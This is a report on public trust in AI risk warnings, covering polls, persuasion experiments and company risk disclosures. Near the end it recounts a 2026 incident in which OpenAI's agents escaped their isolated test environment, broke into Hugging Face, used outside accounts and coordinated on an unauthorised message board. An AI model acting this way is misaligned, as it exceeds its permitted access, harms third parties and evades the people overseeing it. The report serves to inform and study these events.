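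A similar gap appears for government. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, more than three times the share who trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a compatible result from a 2025 survey of all 50 states, in which 41 per cent feared that federal AI rules would not go far enough, 27 per cent feared they would go too far, and the rest were unsure. Some of the distrust is not specific to AI, since other polling finds that only 17 per cent of Americans trust their government to do what is right.

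Trust in governments varies far more between countries. The Stanford report draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025, which asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54 per cent. Singapore was highest at 81 per cent, followed by Indonesia at 76. Britain was at 39 per cent and the United States was lowest at 31. The British figure dates from about 20 months before Burnham's warning to MPs, so it doesn't reflect the public's response to him.

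Singapore's high figure may reflect competent administration, a booming technology sector or reluctance to criticise the state to a pollster, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 25 countries in spring 2025, with "effectively" in place of "responsibly". In the United States, 44 per cent trusted their own government and 47 per cent did not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Most leading AI companies are American, but foreign audiences are likely to be sceptical of warnings or reassurances from Washington.

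Citizens who say they trust independent experts are not especially keen to pay for research with public money. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025 and funded by the University of Wisconsin–Madison and several foundations. It found that 46.5 per cent supported federal funding for AI research and 32 per cent opposed it, while 52 per cent supported industry funding and 24 per cent opposed it. The question was about AI research in general, and respondents may simply have wanted companies to bear the cost. But researchers fail the first test of independence if companies pay them to study the companies' own products.

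### Using AI responsibly

For *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026 which people and institutions they trusted to use AI responsibly. Each net score is the share who say a person or institution can be trusted minus the share who say they cannot. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. Schools and universities scored −3, AI companies −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28.

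Journalists, who carry most warnings to the public, therefore rate below the companies they report on. But the question was about how news organisations use AI, and a reader who dislikes machine-written articles might still believe a reporter's account of a safety failure.

The table compares how Americans rated their government and AI companies on five different questions.

| Survey | Question | Government | AI companies |
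| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, in Stanford HAI, spring 2025 | Trust to regulate AI effectively | 44% | not asked |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, March–April 2025 | Trust to regulate AI responsibly | 31% | not asked |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI | second | fourth |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 20% | 15% |
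| Laughlin, May 2026 | Trust to use AI responsibly | −28 (net) | −14 (net) |

The differences in the government column are too large to be sampling error, and timing is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between Pew and Ipsos, which asked in the same season. A person may want officials to write rules for AI and still fear what they would do with it, for example in surveillance. The last row also uses a different measure. A net score of −14 could mean that 20 per cent trust AI companies and 34 per cent distrust them, or that the figures are 43 and 57 per cent. Anthropic's 15 per cent does not show the level of distrust, because its base includes people who had no view.

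Morning Consult's results vary with the question asked. When it asked Americans in April 2026 whether they trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing", the average net score for ten brands was +8.5. A month later, AI companies as a group scored −14 for using AI responsibly. People who like Gemini or Copilot may not think of them when a pollster mentions "AI companies". Around three-quarters of Americans either do not know Anthropic and xAI or have no view of them.

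Labs do poorly on trustworthiness and openness about risk, the two parts of credibility that matter for warnings. Only 12 per cent of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13 per cent agreed that the companies are upfront about the risks and limits of their products. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. None of the survey's 32 statements was about companies exaggerating the dangers, so the survey doesn't measure how many people believe the warnings are marketing.

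British polls also find negative views of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026), published in October, reported that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants, though this doesn't show whether they believe what the companies say. A December 2025 YouGov survey found no business sector whose use of AI more Britons trusted than distrusted.

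### Political division

Americans are less divided over AI itself than over most political subjects. Eom and colleagues found that Republicans, Democrats and independents were about equally likely to see AI as risky for society. The Annenberg researchers found that perceptions of AI scientists were less polarised than perceptions of climate scientists.

Trust in the companies is becoming more partisan, though. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Morning Consult found that average net trust in AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. If this continues, a lab's warning may persuade Republicans more than Democrats. However, in the Bryson Gillette survey, conservatives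 were among the groups most likely to trust nobody for guidance.

### Trusting the chatbot but not its maker

CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* describes a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to have more say over AI. The project questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds and found that 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI, which was trusted more than corporations, civil servants and faith leaders.

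The sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with AI. Participants answered through an interface that uses AI, and about 60 per cent of them chose to use AI daily in their personal lives. In Anthropic's American survey, the small group who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies. People in many countries also have little trust in elected representatives, so being trusted more than they are does not show much trust. Respondents also distinguished between advice and power, since only 3.7 per cent would let an AI make the choice for them.

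The project also found that people trust AI tools but distrust the companies that build them. This matters for warnings because a lab decides how to train its chatbot to answer questions about AI risk. Someone who would discount a statement by OpenAI may accept a similar one from ChatGPT, because she does not think of the company as the speaker.

### Trust and support for slowing AI

Trust in government and trust in industry seem to have opposite effects on public opinion about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used AIMS, a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. To measure support for slowing AI down, it asked respondents to rate three statements from 1 to 7, such as "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development". Respondents also answered three questions about their trust in government and three about their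 trust in AI companies.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how trust in government and trust in AI companies each related to support for slowing AI among people who were alike in other respects. They adjusted for age, sex, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, trust in the other institution and trust in AI technology itself. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust in government (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) went with about 0.36 points more support for slowing AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI companies went with about 0.42 points less. Both associations shrank once the researchers also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was, which was the strongest predictor.

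The result for government is weaker than it looks. Two of the three questions behind it ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person could believe without trusting them. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, the effect fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.09. The result also depends on the adjustments. Without them, the three-question measure had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI, and people who scored high on the direct question appear to have supported slowing AI less. People who trust governments mostly trust AI companies too, and trust in companies seems to cancel out the effect of trust in governments. So a campaign that raised trust in institutions generally would not necessarily raise support for regulation.

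Bullock and colleagues say that they could not test cause and effect. Someone who already wants to slow AI down might come to think better of governments because only governments could do it.

### What sponsors change

Survey sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise, so they can shape the impression a survey gives without falsifying anything. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), its summary of the Bryson Gillette survey, reports that 69 per cent put researchers and international bodies among their most trusted sources on AI safety. That figure combines university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies, so it does not show how many people trust each one. The summary omits the one in five who trust nobody and the low scorers who prefer companies, but the pollster's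 full report includes both.

Anthropic's finding that AI companies were the least trusted institution it asked about is more believable, by the reasoning about unexpected advice, because Anthropic had less reason to publish it. Publishing it could still help Anthropic, which presented the survey alongside its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing. A lab that wants a reputation for caution can benefit when the public distrusts other labs.

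Sponsors can also describe the same attitude differently. The Bryson Gillette report credits people who know more about AI with "a healthy skepticism". The Tony Blair Institute supports faster adoption of AI. Its *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports a poll with Ipsos in which 38 per cent of British adults named lack of trust as a barrier to adopting AI, and calls the gap between public attitudes and the government's ambitions "a serious problem". Morning Consult, which sells brand tracking to companies, treats distrust as a threat to the industry.

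Questions about catastrophe are a good test of how much a survey's sponsor affects its results. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports the figure from Anthropic's survey, and the Future of Life Institute cites the American YouGov poll.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laughlin, US, May 2026 | AI companies' products pose a real risk of ending human civilisation | 20% |
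| Anthropic, US, November–December 2025 | Worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation | 27% |
| YouGov, US, March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| Bryson Gillette, US, September–October 2025 | Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% |
| YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 75% |

The campaign group's figure is more than twice the lab's, which fits their interests. But the highest figure comes from YouGov, which has no obvious stake in the answer and also collected the interviews for Anthropic's low one. Wording probably explains more of the difference than sponsorship. "A threat to humanity" covers much more than extinction, and a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still consider the possibility a good reason not to build something. The Bryson Gillette respondents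 had also just read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

People's use of AI often does not match the trust they report. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. Over the last nine months of that period, the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 to 36 per cent. Some of the new users may distrust AI but use it anyway because an employer expects it or it saves time. Trust and use can also rise together, as they have in Japan, where ChatGPT and Gemini each gained more than 15 points in their share of users in a year.

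A survey that interviews each person once cannot show whether trust or use came first. Heavy users of AI may trust the companies because the products have served them well, or they may have become heavy users because they trusted the companies. None of these pollsters gave respondents an actual warning and checked what they believed afterwards. Someone who tells a pollster she trusts university researchers may never have heard one speak about AI, and when she does, she may pay more attention to the content of the warning than to the speaker's job. Only an experiment can show whether the content or the speaker's job matters more.

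## Experiments: whether the speaker changes the effect of a warning

Researchers measure a speaker effect by attaching different names to the same message and randomly assigning each person to read one version. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics and existing opinions, so a difference in their responses that is too large to be chance must come from the name.

Most designs add a control group that reads nothing. Suppose 40 per cent of the control group want stricter rules for AI, compared with 50 per cent of people who read a warning from a scientist and 47 per cent of those who read the same warning from a lab. The warning raises support by 10 percentage points when it comes from the scientist and by 7 when it comes from the lab, so both speakers persuade people and the speaker effect is 3 points.

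Researchers also choose which response to measure. Landrum and colleagues measured how credible people found health advice. Experiments that measure beliefs are a better guide to a warning's effect, because a reader can find one source more credible than another and still believe the same thing after reading either.

### A scientist against a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether it matters who tells people about AI's effect on the environment. They recruited 2,142 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read nothing. The others read a positive or a negative paragraph from either a scientist or a journalist.

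The negative paragraph warned that AI's energy use could rival that of entire countries, and that building AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. The positive one said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050. The scientist's and journalist's versions differed only in a few words, such as "scientific study" or "news article", and in the source they linked to.

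Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each paragraph moved the average compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Paragraph | From a scientist | From a journalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | Negative | −10.1 | −10.9 |
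| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Negative | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI that controls heating and cooling | Positive | +14.5 | +16.4 |

Readers of the positive and negative paragraphs ended up about 50 points apart on whether AI is good for the environment. Changing the speaker made a difference of about 2 points at most, even though participants had very different levels of trust in the speakers. Before reading, they had rated their trust in information from scientists at about 74 out of 100 and in information from the news media at about 47. The warning lowered the average by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. If beliefs had moved in proportion to trust, the journalist's warning would have lowered it by only about 18.

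The experiment could have missed a small difference between speakers. The researchers aimed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, which is roughly 12 points on this scale. Their standard errors suggest that the journalist's warning could have been anywhere from 10 points more powerful than the scientist's to 6 points less powerful.

In the row on stricter rules, the gap between the scientist and the journalist is only 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, even though the warning raised support significantly only when it came from the scientist. The speakers differed significantly on just one of the 14 outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and chance alone could produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

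Brodeur and colleagues asked participants to recall the source but, unlike Landrum and colleagues, did not exclude those who got it wrong. Their result therefore better describes ordinary readers, some of whom skip the attribution. They also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which the content of the message made a difference but the choice among four types of messenger did not.

The main limitation is the choice of speakers. The journalist was passing on scientists' work, and neither speaker sold or regulated AI. If the reasoning about interested speakers is right, a lab should produce a larger speaker effect than either of them.

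### Governments, companies and machines

*How the European Commission can use behavioural insights to combat misinformation* describes an experiment that tested a public authority as the speaker, with more than 5,000 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read an article that made a false claim about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some also read a general alert about misleading techniques beforehand, and others read a refutation of the claim afterwards. Some versions of these texts named the European Commission as the source, and others named no source.

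Both kinds of text roughly halved the odds that a reader would strongly agree with the false claim, and naming the Commission made no significant difference overall. But among people with little trust in the EU, a refutation with the Commission's name on it did less to damage the article's credibility than the same refutation without a name. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the main result, because Greece was the only individual country where it was significant, and because the researchers measured trust at the end, when the experiment might already have changed it.

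The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, led the study, according to AlphaGalileo's *Misinformation and disinformation*. The Commission presumably hoped to find that it could correct falsehoods under its own name, but the researchers still published the awkward result about people who distrust the EU. It is less clear how far their findings apply to AI, because a refutation includes its evidence, while people often have to take the speaker's word for a warning about future AI.

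*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI system. When the two sources agreed, people trusted the warnings more and were more willing to protect themselves. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

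Following the higher warning can be sensible even for someone who thinks its source is usually wrong. Suppose she would lose a day by leaving home, and staying through a flood would be as bad for her as losing 50 days. She should leave if the chance of a flood is more than one in 50, and even a poor source can raise her estimate above that. A citizen who distrusts a lab might still follow its advice not to give a chatbot her bank details, because doing so takes almost no effort. She would need better evidence before supporting a precaution with larger drawbacks, such as delaying a new medical technology.

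Another Chinese experiment compared AI companies, the government and scientists directly. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains answers from 635 adults, collected in April 2026. Each participant spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after seeing the post, and also rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI.

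Zhang has published the raw data and the design but no results. The comparison of visible and invisible risks could be especially useful, because people who cannot see a risk presumably have to rely more on the speaker. But the sample is split across many versions, with only about 106 readers per speaker. The experiment therefore has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two speakers only if the difference is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, almost twice what Brodeur and colleagues planned for. Even if Zhang's data show no difference between labs and scientists, a moderate speaker effect could still exist.

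Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied how AI companies could become more trusted. They described imaginary companies by five features, each at one of three levels, and had each participant rate 40 of the 243 possible combinations. Transparency and willingness to act on customers' feedback raised trust most. Following national or international standards also helped, while reliability and the quality of the training data mattered less.

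The researchers told participants in this experiment how transparent each company was. Outside the experiment, people often have only the company's own claim that it is transparent, and a company that isn't transparent can make the same claim.

### Changing the message

Other researchers have varied the message instead of the speaker. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

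Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they stayed alert to present harms, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that such warnings are a distraction, in which worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. But critics such as Kayser-Bril are also concerned about politicians' priorities. Parliaments have limited time for debate, so a warning could keep a bill on discrimination from being debated even if every voter still cared about discrimination.

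People can become more afraid of a danger without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

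They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They therefore have an interest in finding a message that works, but not in this particular result. They say that warnings of mortal danger had moved their own community to action, so the finding that such warnings do badly went against their experience. Their test compared topics, not speakers, so it doesn't show whether a trade union would be a better source than a lab for a warning about jobs.

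An experiment on health chatbots suggests that a warning can lower trust without improving judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults read sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. A baseline group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first worked through a series of cards, each explaining a risk and giving an example of a poor answer. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

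Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining why chatbots make mistakes had no clear additional effect. Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but their confidence was slightly lower (3.85 against 3.97), though the difference could be due to chance.

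The cards made participants who knew more about AI more confident in their decisions. Participants who knew less lost more trust but gained no confidence. However, the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer chatbots to a search engine for medical questions, but did not change their preference for chatbots as emotional company.

The procedure may partly explain the size of the fall in trust. People who read the cards also rated each risk's importance and wrote about it minutes before answering questions about trust, while the baseline group skipped that stage. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone became better at spotting a wrong answer, which O'Neill's idea of well-placed trust would require.

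Warnings about AI also reach people who already trust AI less than other science. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, showed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel short news items about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

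The panel is a better sample than most online experiments use, but the comparison is loose because the paired items covered different subjects. In the dating pair, for example, one item was about romantic chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. People may find it easier to trust a finding about the brain than a product meant to replace their partner. Participants were also judging the advance, not the person reporting it, so a low score doesn't mean they doubted the report.

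### A talk and some focus groups

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote on the danger of advanced AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion and put counterarguments to Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

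Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

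There was no control group, but one that stayed at home would have added little, because few people would change their minds about extinction in an hour. The more serious problem is that attendees answered the same question again just after hearing a speaker argue for a high number, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher one. A better comparison would have been a group that heard an equally confident speaker argue for a low number.

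Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than if upward and downward shifts were equally likely. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out social pressure. About 180 people attended, so the results cover about half the audience. Forty people who answered the first survey don't appear in the second, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the average would be too high.

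The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate was already around 50 per cent before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Soares was also one of the researchers, so he had a stake in showing that the talk worked. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the researchers list most of these problems. But the survey can't separate the effect of Soares from the effect of his arguments, because everyone heard the same arguments from him.

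Focus groups offer some evidence about how people respond to warnings from AI labs. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of groups in July and August, in which participants reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

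In the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive, and that people no longer dismissed warnings of future dangers as scaremongering.

The difference between the rounds can't all be attributed to the change of script. The researchers also rewrote other passages between the rounds, for instance to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and they did not assign participants to the scripts at random. They give no group sizes. The same people might have reacted differently a few weeks later because AI was in the news. The researchers could have ruled out most of these other explanations by randomly assigning half of the groups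 to each script in the same week.

Their account is still plausible even without the focus groups. Whether people believe a chief executive's prediction of catastrophe depends on how far they trust the chief executive, but other people can check an incident that has already happened. Participants who thought Altman was advertising his company could still be alarmed by what its model had done.

### Why people believe speakers they distrust

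These experiments help explain why surveys poorly predict whom people will listen to. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the less trusted speaker was just as persuasive as the more trusted one, which could have several explanations.

People may distrust a speaker in general but accept a particular claim. Someone who says she doesn't trust the news media may be thinking of political bias, and she probably doesn't suspect a reporter of inventing figures for Ireland's electricity consumption. The paragraph gave figures and a source, so readers did not have to rely much on the journalist's character.

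Readers may also fail to notice who is speaking. Suppose a speaker's name shifts beliefs by 10 points among people who notice it, and four in ten notice. The average shift would then be 4 points, which is too small for an experiment like Brodeur and colleagues' to detect reliably.

People may also give a lab's warning more weight because it seems to go against the lab's interests. The focus groups don't show that this happened among conservatives, who may have thought the warnings were good for business. Their reaction is more surprising given Morning Consult's polling, which found that Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do. Perhaps trusting a company's products makes people doubt that the products are dangerous. The focus groups are too weak to settle the question, but they suggest that even a lab popular with conservatives can't count on them to believe its warnings.

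Trust in the speaker probably matters most when a warning contains little evidence. If a chief executive says in a single sentence that AI could end civilisation, people have nothing to check, so they have to judge the claim by who made it. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of a warning, one with evidence and one without, and attributing each to a lab, a government and an independent expert. If this explanation is right, the warning's effect would vary more between speakers in the version without evidence.

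### What one reading cannot show

Most of these experiments measure people's beliefs minutes after they read something, while a public campaign may go on for years. Suppose a government repeats a message every week, and each repetition adds 6 points to support for a policy. If people keep 80 per cent of the accumulated gain from one week to the next, the total will approach 30 points. If they keep 20 per cent, it will never exceed 7.5. A single-exposure experiment would measure 6 points in both cases. Brodeur and colleagues list how long their effects last and the role of repeated exposure as questions for later research.

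Repetition could also increase the speaker effect. A reader who skips over the speaker's name on one message may recognise it by the twentieth and have an opinion about the speaker. Experiments that show each person one message would miss this.

These experiments also make people pay attention. Participants in Zhang's experiment had to wait 40 seconds before moving on, but a Weibo user who dislikes AI companies can scroll past their posts in one second. Trust may therefore affect whether people read a warning more than whether they believe it after reading it. In an ordinary news feed, a distrusted speaker could persuade far fewer people than a trusted one, even if both were equally persuasive to those who read them.

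The participants are also unusual readers. The control group in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment spent about 13 hours a week on Prolific, for pay, and the average participant used chatbots more than once or twice a week. People who regularly answer questionnaires for pay may read instructions more carefully than the public does, or guess more easily what a researcher hopes to find. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still fair, but the effect may be larger or smaller among people who have never used a chatbot.

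Outside an experiment, a government's warning also competes with replies from companies, rival politicians and journalists. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants rejected many of its claims, such as the promise that AI would be an infinitely patient tutor for children. But a company with a large advertising budget would probably find better arguments and repeat them more often.

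A speaker's reputation changes as the public compares warnings with events. If the attack that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of doesn't come, people may pay less attention to its next warning. That could be a mistake, because the first warning may have prompted precautions that prevented the attack.

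## The public record: what labs, governments and campaigners have said

People can compare a speaker's warnings with later events only if the warnings are on record, and most of the world's largest companies have published none. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 large companies for any admission that AI carries risks. They estimate that 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge none (margin of error 54 to 70 per cent).

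### What the largest companies admit

The researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some also work at the University of Queensland. They took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. Each randomly drawn company counts as nine in the estimate. Of the top 100, 68 acknowledged at least one risk. The overall figure implies that about 35 of the other 100 did.

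A language model screened almost 14,000 search results from the companies' websites, and a person then chose 539 documents to keep, including an annual report from every company. The model compared passages with a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications. For a risk to count, a company needed only to recognise that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response. The researchers emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

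In a companion study, 272 experts judged how severe the harm from the same risks was likely to be by 2030. The table shows some of the companies' acknowledgements beside the experts' judgements.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) | Among the experts' five most severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | no |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | yes |
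| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | no |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | no |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | yes |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | no |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | yes |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | yes |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could let an AI system cause mass harm. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against human goals, especially those of its designers or users. Competitive dynamics arise when developers or states race each other at the expense of safety. Power centralisation means that power becomes concentrated in whoever controls advanced AI.

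Across the whole list, a risk's severity did not predict whether companies mentioned it. Their sector's vulnerability to the risk, which experts rated on a five-point scale, was a little better at predicting this. Each extra point raised the chance that a company acknowledged the risk by about 7 percentage points. Even so, companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk left it out 77 per cent of the time. Saeri and colleagues think companies report what could hurt their own finances and neglect harms to other people. A bank, for example, loses money when criminals use AI for fraud, but a race between labs may never appear in its accounts.

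Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two acknowledged misalignment. More of the top 100 companies described measures against AI risks than named a risk. Seventy-one described a measure, and at least three of them named no risk.

A company may manage a risk well and never mention it, and Saeri and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that does nothing. Because so many companies are silent, readers can infer almost nothing from any one company's silence. The review also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they are not publicly traded, so it mostly describes firms that use AI or build specialised versions of it. The researchers collected the documents in early 2026, before the year's best-known AI accident.

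Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the MIT group's other funders are in the sample. None of them would obviously gain from the result, and the researchers have published their data and code.

They want governments to require the disclosures that companies now make voluntarily. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, with additions for its sector and for its role in developing or using AI. As a precedent, they cite research on climate reporting, which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after Britain made them publish the figures.

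### One intrusion, several accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can compare what each chose to disclose and when.

Hugging Face spoke first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

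Hugging Face also complained that safety guardrails had blocked its staff when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. They used an open model on their own computers instead. The lesson suited the company, whose business depends on open models, though it added that this was no argument against guardrails. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, later retold the story at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, focusing on the open model. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, he acknowledged that open models can help attackers too.

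OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that it had broken into another company, in a post under a headline about how the two would "partner to address" a security incident. The headline did not mention the break-in, but the text described it clearly. The text also mentioned the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. Critics who think alarm is a form of advertising could fairly cite this post, although a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to confess to a break-in.

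OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. The dates came out five weeks later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own agents until 20 July. The July statement was true of OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents during the attack.

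OpenAI and Hugging Face were careful with each other in public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". He also gave OpenAI a friendly quote for its post. It was not yet clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

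A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. Forlini (2026) compared them for Fortune in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Readers needed both to put the story together. Hugging Face gave exact dates for the attack and named Anthropic's models as the ones that had refused to help. OpenAI's update included facts missing from the longer report, such as the name of the outside software its agents had exploited. It also admitted that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

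On 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. This was 20 days after the first public notice of the attack.

### What the investigators added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

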